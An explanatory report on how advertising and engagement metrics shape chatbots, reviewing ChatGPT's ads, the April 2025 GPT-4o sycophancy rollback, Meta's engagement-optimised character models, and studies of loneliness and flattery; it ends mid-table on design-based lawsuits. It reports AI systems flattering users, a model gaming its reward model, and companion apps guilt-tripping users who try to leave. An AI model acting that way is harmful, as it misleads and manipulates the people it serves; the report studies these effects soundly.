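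ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly since its launch in February 2026. By 31 August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August and over 100,000 by October. By then, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a rate of $3 billion a year, up from $2 billion before the holidays, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That rate may not last, since it followed the Cyber Monday shopping rush.

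ChatGPT's ads bring in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, or $2.50 for each weekly user. That is about 1.5% of what Meta earned from advertising in 2025. OpenAI also sells subscriptions, business contracts and developer access, so it depends on advertisers far less than Meta does, although that rate of ad revenue has tripled in about three months.

ChatGPT's ads also reward a different kind of attention. A specially trained language model reads several turns of a conversation to infer what the person wants, and advertisers bid for the slot in an auction, as Osmundson explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). An advertiser will pay to reach someone comparing tents but gains little from someone who spends the night describing a divorce. If that conversation turns to mental health, OpenAI's January rules keep ads out of it. The direct incentive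 is to get people to use ChatGPT for their shopping as often as possible. Long personal conversations might still help the business indirectly, if people shop with the chatbot they already confide in.

OpenAI chooses ads for ChatGPT in a separate system from the one that writes the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) notes that, as a result, a fault in the ad service doesn't delay a reply. The separation also makes it harder for advertisers to pay for favorable mentions in answers, but it doesn't stop the company from training the answering model to bring people back, which would create more conversations in which to show ads.

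A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that OpenAI's promise not to seek more of people's time would be the hardest to keep once ads gave the company a reason to seek it. The columnist thought OpenAI could probably honour its promises on labelling and personal data for now, since Meta had adapted when Apple let iPhone users block tracking in 2021.

Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, promising that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no ads. It gave the example of a user who has trouble sleeping: an assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

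Anthropic's case for keeping ads out of Claude repeats the humane-technology advocates' argument almost word for word, but Anthropic is also a competitor with a product to sell. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) describes the Super Bowl campaign Anthropic built around the promise, with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. A subscription business also wants people to return, so going without ads removes only part of the incentive to hold attention. Anthropic also leaves open the possibility of changing the policy, saying it will explain its reasons if it ever has to revisit the decision.

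Other companies have made no such promise or are moving toward advertising. Forrester notes that Microsoft's Copilot carried ads before ChatGPT did. On 5 December, Dosi (2026) reported in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that a Google DeepMind job listing pointed to ads in Gemini based on users' conversations. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, describes the plan as a way to offset slowing growth in Google's advertising business. The listing suggests that Google is preparing such ads, but the company could still drop the plan.

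### How a return rate can turn into flattery

A company can end up with a flattering chatbot even if nobody there asked for one. Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles of reply. With style A, the chatbot tells a user that her business plan has a flaw, then helps her fix it. With style B, it praises the plan first and gently mentions the flaw near the end. The developer scores each style on helpfulness and on how many users come back the next day. All the numbers are invented.

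| | Helpfulness | Users returning |
|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Style B | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The developer combines the scores, giving returning users a weight w and helpfulness the rest:

score = (1 − w) × helpfulness + w × returning

The score is 0.80 − 0.20w for style A and 0.74 − 0.02w for style B. Style B scores higher when 0.18w is greater than 0.06, which means w is above one third. At a weight of 0.30, A scores 0.740 and B scores 0.734. At 0.40, B scores 0.732 and A scores 0.720, so the developer ends up with a chatbot that flatters, even though the formula has no term for flattery and helpfulness still counts for more than half of the score.

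The threshold also depends on who rates helpfulness. If the raters enjoy a little praise and give B 0.77 instead of 0.74, B wins at any weight above one fifth. If they give it more than 0.80, B wins even with no weight on returning users, which is the sycophancy that preference training can cause by itself.

Return rates can be a useful measure, because people also come back to a chatbot that was right last time. A third style that was both more helpful and more popular would beat the other two whatever weight the company gave each measure. The problem arises when the two measures favor different styles and the company can't tell why.

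A company can also select for return rates without training on them. Suppose it trains ten versions on helpfulness alone, tries each on a small group of users, and releases the one that brings most people back. The effect is similar to training on return rates. A statement about what a company trains for therefore leaves out how it decides what to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had realised that something was wrong. The chatbot was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

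OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The software developer Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

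It deserves the comparison. OpenAI explains there that the last stage of training uses a set of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

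OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse. It also found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user increased the sycophancy, but had no evidence of a broad effect. These are the company's early conclusions, and it didn't publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time.

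According to the account of the launch decision, OpenAI's standard tests looked good. So did its A/B test, in which the company gave a small group of users the new model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company didn't test for it before launches. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because users had liked it.

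The episode is good evidence for the last part of the path, from measurement to behaviour. Users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to launch, and the resulting model flattered users. The episode is much weaker evidence about the role of money. ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, and a thumbs-up measures approval of one answer, not how long users stay or how often they return. The company did include patterns of use in its A/B test, but it hasn't said how much weight it gave them.

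OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users to keep, and it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within four days once they noticed the flattery. A company that depends on returning users can lose them by flattering them too crudely. That risk protects users against a chatbot that praises everything they write, but it probably protects them less against one that is slightly too agreeable. Some users also want the warmth. Anderson and colleagues point out that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it later became cold.

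OpenAI then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when its metrics look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small changes. In its first account it had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. If it measures that satisfaction by whether people keep coming back, its remedy for relying too much on thumbs-up ratings could introduce the measure that favours style B.

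### Meta's engagement flywheel

Meta, by contrast, aimed for engagement from the start. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers write that they "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Over 15 months ending in April 2025, they built 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1, Meta's openly released model. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

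They judged each version by two measures. Breadth is the share of time periods in which the average user chats at all, and depth is the amount of engagement per user among those who chat at least once:

breadth = average over all users of (periods with a chat ÷ periods in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

If each period is a day and 1,000 people chat on 1,400 of their combined 7,000 days in a week, breadth is 0.20. Nie and colleagues define depth only as an "aggregate engagement measure", so it's unclear whether it counts minutes, messages or something else.

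To test a new version, they randomly assigned some users to it and others to the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups after seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved engagement, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. In the example above, an 8.8% rise would mean 1,523 days with a chat instead of 1,400. Because the assignment was random, the tests are good evidence that the new models caused the increase during that week. The tests can't show whether the increase lasted after the novelty wore off, and Nie and colleagues say the characters' overall growth wasn't entirely due to the models.

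Meta's researchers couldn't tell from a single reply whether a user would return days later, so they relied on proxies, as the designers of feeds do. Their main proxy was a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. They also built models of users' behaviour, including one that estimated the chance that a person would send another message within ten minutes and one that estimated the chance of a thumbs-up.

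The behavioural models proved unreliable. People tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when they are thanking the chatbot and saying goodbye, so the thumbs-up model learned to give flattering replies high scores. Nie and colleagues recognised this as the problem OpenAI had met. They decided against using such models as direct targets in the final stage of training, known as reinforcement learning, in which a system gets better at exploiting any flaw in its target. But they kept the models that predicted a further message and a thumbs-up for an earlier step, in which the chatbot writes several replies and the developers choose the best ones as training examples. Predictions of whether a user would carry on chatting therefore still influenced what the chatbot learned.

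The reward model scored Version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons drawn from users' chats, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In comparisons from internal chats, Version 12 won only 43.7%. Among real users, breadth of engagement barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model, apparently partly by using many emojis. The researchers then capped win rates under the reward model at 65% and aimed for 60%, and engagement rose again with later versions.

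The ceiling is a sensible way to protect the engagement figures from a faulty proxy, but it wouldn't catch a model that raised engagement by making people dependent on it. The paper's other safeguards deal with harmful content and privacy. Automatic filters reject unsafe characters, messages and replies, people review the doubtful characters, and each new model must withstand a round of deliberate attacks before release. The researchers also tracked preachy replies, needless refusals and cheerful language, but the measures they list don't include users' sleep, loneliness or wish to cut down their use.

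Some of the extra engagement surely came from a better product. Early versions often ignored the personality a user had written for a character, and the share of replies that did so fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The researchers also fixed a fault that made the chatbot answer Hindi speakers in English, and people are no worse off if they chat more because it now answers in their language. Other gains look more like the result of old social media tricks. The model learned to send unrequested pictures when it predicted they would enrich the chat, and the version that introduced this, along with other improvements, raised breadth by 2.1%. An unexpected picture resembles the variable reward that Harris complained about in 2013.

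The analogy with social media holds at nearly every point for companion-style products inside a social network. Meta depends on advertising, set engagement as the goal, and used predictions of engagement to develop the model. The paper shows what the company intended for this product, but it doesn't prove that users were worse off. Nor does it show that every chatbot is built with the same intentions. Nie and colleagues themselves contrast their work with assistants built mainly to be knowledgeable and truthful.

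### What the companies promise and who can check

OpenAI's written promises differ from Meta's approach. In August 2025 the company said its goal wasn't to hold people's attention and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. It began to suggest breaks during long sessions, in a message with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's Model Spec also explicitly discourages sycophancy, as the company noted when it explained the GPT-4o failure. But the Model Spec was already in force when that failure happened, and it didn't prevent flattery in a model whose reward signals favoured it.

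Anthropic published a new version of its constitution in January 2026, and describes the document as its vision of Claude's character and a guide for training. Genuine helpfulness is one of the constitution's core principles, and in its statement against ads the company argues that they could work against this principle. In the same statement, Anthropic admits that nobody yet understands very well how the goals developers set turn into particular behaviour. This is a good reason to treat any such document, including Anthropic's, as a statement of intent.

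The wording of OpenAI's promises also leaves a gap, because time spent is only one kind of engagement. OpenAI says it tracks how often people return, and it could keep its promise about time while releasing whichever model brings people back on the most days. That might be harmless if people return because they got what they came for, but keeping the promise wouldn't show whether that is why they return.

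Anyone with an account can check whether ads appear, whether they are labeled and which plans have them. Researchers can give the same flawed business plan to several chatbots and count how often each one praises it. They can repeat the test after every update, so a company would find it hard to hide a large change. But to learn why a chatbot flatters users, researchers would need to know the reward signals, their weights and the measures the company used to decide on the launch.

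Without those, people guess at motives from the behaviour. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users there saw the chatbot's habit of ending with an offer, such as "Would you like me to...", as a trick to keep them typing. They may be right, but the same offer saves a person some effort when it matches what they want to do next, and a reader can't tell from the text of a reply which motive is behind it.

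Interviews have the same limit. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, some because they couldn't afford therapy. The researchers argue that the main design incentives favour engagement over well-being. Their interviews are good evidence of why people came to rely on chatbots and found it hard to stop, but users can't say what a company rewarded in training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's statements on sycophancy with its actions, likewise had to rely on public reports.

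Companies publish some results, though usually the reassuring ones. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it didn't give the numbers or say how it measured trust. Meta's paper is more useful, despite its vague definition of depth, because it gives results for individual versions, including the one that failed. OpenAI could do the same for ChatGPT by listing the measures it uses to decide whether to launch a release and reporting how each release changed the number of days on which people return.

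## What has been measured about harm to users?

Designing a product for engagement doesn't necessarily harm its users, so the case against chatbots also requires evidence about how they affect people. Psychologists still disagree about whether social media harmed a generation, though campaigners often assume it did and that chatbots will do the same. The studies of chatbots are recent and mostly short-term, and their results are more mixed than the headlines about them.

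### The dispute over social media and teenagers

Jonathan Haidt's case against smartphones and social media starts from the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature* and argued that the science doesn't support his explanation. She wrote that researchers had searched for large effects for years and had mostly found small or mixed ones, or none. Where depression and heavy use are linked over time, she thinks the more likely reason is that young people who are already struggling use the platforms more.

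The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about how to interpret them. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 American and British teenagers. They found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt objects that this combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, he puts the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20, or roughly 2% to 4% of the differences. He adds that even when the correlation is weak, the heaviest users can differ greatly from non-users. In British data he cites, girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent none. Orben's 2022 work found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain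 ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

Experiments should show more reliably than surveys whether social media harms users, but they haven't settled the question. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. A much larger trial before the 2020 election found that emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. The participants in both studies were adults, although the debate is mostly about teenagers.

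The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had combined breaks of a few days, when heavy users may feel something like withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which tended to help. Their deeper objection is that a girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it loses touch with them, so an experiment on individuals can't show what would happen if the whole school left.

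Official reviews of this evidence have reached different conclusions, partly because they address different questions. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The US Surgeon General warned the same year that nobody had shown it to be safe enough for children. A parent can accept the committee's conclusion and still reasonably act on the Surgeon General's warning. But anyone who predicts that chatbots will repeat the harm of social media is extrapolating from an average effect that is small in most studies and that some researchers doubt exists.

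### Are heavy users lonely because they chat?

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

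The first version reported that voice had small advantages over text, but that these faded with heavier use. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more still did worse on the four measures, whichever group they were in. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but not the amount of use, so this correlation is no better evidence of cause than a survey would be.

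Nolan's (2025) Fortune article was titled *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. But Fang was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

Heavy chatbot users can be lonelier than light users even if chatbots don't cause loneliness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely before they ever open a chatbot, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Lonely people have more free evenings, so 30% of them become heavy users, compared with 10% of everyone else. The heavy users then include 60 people who are lonely and 80 who aren't. So 43% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 16% of light users. That gap is almost as wide as the one Haidt cites for girls who spend five hours a day on social media.

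Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes some of this problem, but that adjustment can't account for what happens during the month. If someone's relationship ends in the second week, she may become lonelier and also chat more, and the statistics will look as though chatting made her lonelier.

The trial has two other limits. It had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can say whether the slight average fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from the season. Participants also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, far less than the all-night conversations that worry the advocates.

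OpenAI also examined ordinary use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, affection or pet names. They focused on about 6,000 unusually heavy users of the voice mode. Even in that group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but for a few the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use fell or stayed level for most people and rose for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives explained the increases.

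*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a companion chatbot service where people talk with invented characters. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The survey measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, and 237 participants also donated their chats.

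People who used the chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being. At the same intensity, those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, whether the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated reasons, their descriptions of the relationship or the chats themselves. The intensity score partly measures enthusiasm, since it includes emotional connection to the chatbots as well as time spent, so the first result doesn't mean that spending more time with them is good for people.

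Zhang and colleagues write that they can't establish cause because they surveyed everyone only once. Stanford was less careful in its summary, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), which quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A single survey can't show that anyone became lonelier. The title's claim about vulnerable users also fits the paper's findings badly. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but the link between companionship and lower well-being was about as strong for them as for people with many. The link between intense use and *higher* well-being was strongest among people with few close contacts.

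Studies that follow the same people for longer help show the order of events. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study which suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them may then deepen it. More chatbot use didn't lead to less social connection later, however, and the researchers called their analyses exploratory. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up by Zhang's group, reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people, which is the sequence the advocates fear. But people chose their own level of use, so something else in their lives could drive both the companionship and the lower well-being.

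Averages may also hide opposite experiences. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots. The same systems had good, bad and neutral outcomes, and seemed to intensify whatever emotional state a person was already in. A researcher quoted in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* compares the enthusiasm for these products with the unquestioning welcome people once gave social media. She also says that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us", which fits the survey results.

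### Taking the chatbot away, or handing one out

To learn how chatbots affect users, researchers have to decide at random who uses them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 625 American ChatGPT users into two groups between May and July 2026, asking 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people were using their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

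Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't detectably change. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a last survey two weeks after the experiment.

These people weren't using ChatGPT as a friend, which is awkward for the advocates' theory. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. The benefit wasn't larger for people who normally spent more time with AI each day, but it was larger for those who had had an account longer. If the finding is right, a chatbot can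 make people a little lonelier just by being useful, without flattery or design for engagement. That fits the Center for Humane Technology panel's later argument about the value of friction much better than it fits the original complaint about attention.

The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the others. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and studies that detect much smaller effects than they were designed for tend to overestimate them. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to stop for that amount. Among those who stopped for two weeks, 42% said their social lives had improved and another 42% reported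 little or no change.

The effect is about as large as the gain from leaving Facebook in 2018, though on a different measure. Haidt's explanation for small effects doesn't easily apply to chatbots, because a person who stops using ChatGPT isn't cut off from friends who still use it. A trial on individuals should therefore come closer to measuring the full effect of chatbots than of social media.

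SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, that included nearly 300 students in their first term, a group that might need a chatbot's company. For two weeks, some texted with a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked every day with a chatbot built to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, and apparently no worse. The trial therefore counts against the companies' promise to relieve loneliness, but it doesn't show that two weeks with a supportive chatbot makes lonely students lonelier.

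Other research has found at least a short-term benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the marketing scholar Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after a session with a companion chatbot, by about as much as after talking with another person. The two results can both be true, because De Freitas measured how people felt around each session, while Li measured how lonely they were after two weeks. A chatbot could make someone feel better each evening without making them less lonely over time.

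### What flattery does

The experiments on sycophancy come closer to testing the advocates' central idea that what pleases users can also harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

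People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better, and were more likely to say they would use it again. One possible explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot's replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

A company that watches only ratings and return visits would pick the sycophantic version. But the harm the experiment measured is modest. People stated their intentions right after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

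The main trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included 1,364 American adults. Some had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no assigned chatbot. Comparison with the neutral version separates the effect of being flattered from the effect of not being contradicted.

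| Outcome after three weeks | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social life (7-point scale) | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 |
| Preference for asking close friends and family, not the AI, for advice | Weaker by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |

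The participants enjoyed their friends' company slightly less, but they didn't withdraw from them. The statistics suggest that the effect depended on how close the chatbot came to making people feel as well understood as the people in their lives did. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked with the sycophantic version expected that getting a friend or partner to understand them would take more effort.

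This is the best support so far, though only partial, for the claim of Zak Stein and the Center for Humane Technology that a chatbot can change whom people turn to. The researchers had told the model to agree and had chosen topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so ordinary chatbots probably have weaker effects. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to look at but hadn't made a main test. Mood was no worse with the sycophantic chatbot than with the others. But the effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties, so they are harder to dismiss as a problem for a vulnerable few.

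When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they didn't find its advice more useful. A company can defend this style, as it can defend feeds, by saying that it gives people what they want.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings for users in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some read a banner above the chat saying that they were talking to an AI. Others read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third group also read that this had harmed people's relationships. The rest saw no label.

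Simply stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The stronger labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made them less keen to return. But people remained about as sure that they were right and about as unwilling to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the plausible range for the strongest label extends to a drop of 0.20 in people's certainty that they were right. Even so, labels are a weak remedy if people can trust a flattering chatbot less and still believe what it tells them.

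### Apps that argue with a goodbye

De Freitas has also produced the most direct evidence that some products discourage users from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had GPT play the part of a user on six companion apps and, after four exchanges, send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye.

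Roughly two replies in five used at least one such tactic. Replies from one of the apps, a wellness product called Flourish, used none, so companies can evidently build a companion without them. In follow-up experiments with American adults, the manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra messages, which is unusually good evidence that people were spending more time chatting than they wanted to.

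This evidence doesn't show that anyone planned the manipulative replies. A model that has learned from fiction and clingy human conversations could produce them by itself, and an app's makers might not notice, or might notice and leave them alone because usage rose. The tactics also carried a risk for the apps, because people who recognised the manipulation were more likely to say they would stop using the product. The experiments recorded a few more minutes of irritated typing but didn't track loneliness or dependence.

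### Harms too rare for a trial

The cases that moved the public involve suicides that families blame on chatbots in lawsuits, and people who lost touch with reality during weeks of conversation. Trials with a thousand people provide almost no information about such events. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000 each month, a month-long trial of 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including even one. Even if nobody in the trial had a crisis, the true monthly rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be more than 3.5 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

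Trials also tend to miss the people most at risk, because someone in the middle of a breakdown is unlikely to sign up for a month of questionnaires or to finish them.

Trials miss rare benefits for the same reasons. When Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so those students might have recovered without the app. The same doubt applies to cases gathered by people looking for harm. Nobody can yet say whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

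AI companies can see much more of the harm to users than outsiders can. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With over 800 million weekly users, that meant more than a million people a week. The estimate doesn't show whether talking to ChatGPT left these people better or worse off. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to them afterwards, which even OpenAI usually doesn't know. They would also need to know which version of the model each person was using, and only OpenAI has that information.

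Researchers outside the companies work with the data users give them. The 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats to Zhang and colleagues chose which conversations to share, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had changed its moderation or design during the two years the chats covered.

### Where the claims go further than the evidence

Advocates can fairly say that some companion apps manipulate people who try to leave, that flattery makes people surer of themselves in a quarrel, and that many users prefer flattery. They can also say that emotional reliance on ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group of users who tend to be doing worse, but not yet that heavy use made them worse off. Stein's claim about widespread "subclinical attachment disorders" goes even further beyond the evidence, because none of these studies tested whether chatbots change how people form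 bonds.

The evidence is weakest for children and teenagers, who are the campaign's leading examples and its most urgent concern. The chatbot studies described here recruited adults, and the average age in the OpenAI and MIT trial was 40. Teenagers may well be more susceptible, as Orben's work on social media suggests for some ages. That is a good reason to be cautious with products aimed at them and to do the research, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

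Nobody has published a direct test of the incentive framing. Such a test would give some people a chatbot tuned for engagement and others the same chatbot without the tuning, then ask both groups how they were sleeping, how lonely they felt and whether they wanted to cut down. Meta already did the first part in its seven-day tests of new character models. Adding a short well-being survey would cost a company very little, but no outside researcher can run such tests.

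## How did lawsuits against social media companies create a legal model?

Someone who sues a social media company has to show that the company wronged her and that this contributed to her injury, but she doesn't have to prove that its apps harm teenagers in general. For years, most such lawsuits failed before a jury heard any evidence, because American law protects companies from claims about what their users post. Lawyers for injured teenagers got around this protection by suing over how companies had built their apps, and others later tried the same approach against chatbot makers.

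### Why lawyers avoided suing over content

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to overturn a New York court's decision that held an internet service responsible for an offensive post because the service had deleted some messages and not others. That decision gave every service a reason to delete nothing. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. Someone libelled in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook, although they could sue a newspaper for printing the same words in a letter.

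The First Amendment is a second obstacle. With a few exceptions, such as obscenity and defamation, it prevents courts from making people pay damages for what their speech expresses.

Neither protection covers everything a company does. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a ruling on lawsuits by young users, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court reviewed the limits of Section 230. In one earlier case, a woman could sue Yahoo for breaking its promise to take down a post. In another, a woman could sue a website for failing to warn her, because it allegedly knew that people were using it to find rape victims. Both cases involved material that users had posted (in the second, the woman's own profile), but the women sued over the broken promise and the missing warning. A useful test, from a case about holiday rentals in Santa Monica, is whether the legal duty would necessarily require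 a company to monitor what its users post.

### One complaint, two claims

Suppose a 14-year-old girl scrolls Instagram until 2 a.m. most nights. Many of the posts she sees glorify thinness, and she develops an eating disorder. Her lawyers can describe the endless feed in two ways.

| | Content claim | Design claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did wrong | It filled her feed with posts that glorify thinness | It gave a child a feed with no stopping point |
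| What it should have done | Removed those posts or shown her fewer of them | Ended the feed after a while, or set a time limit |
| Does it have to judge the posts? | Yes | No |
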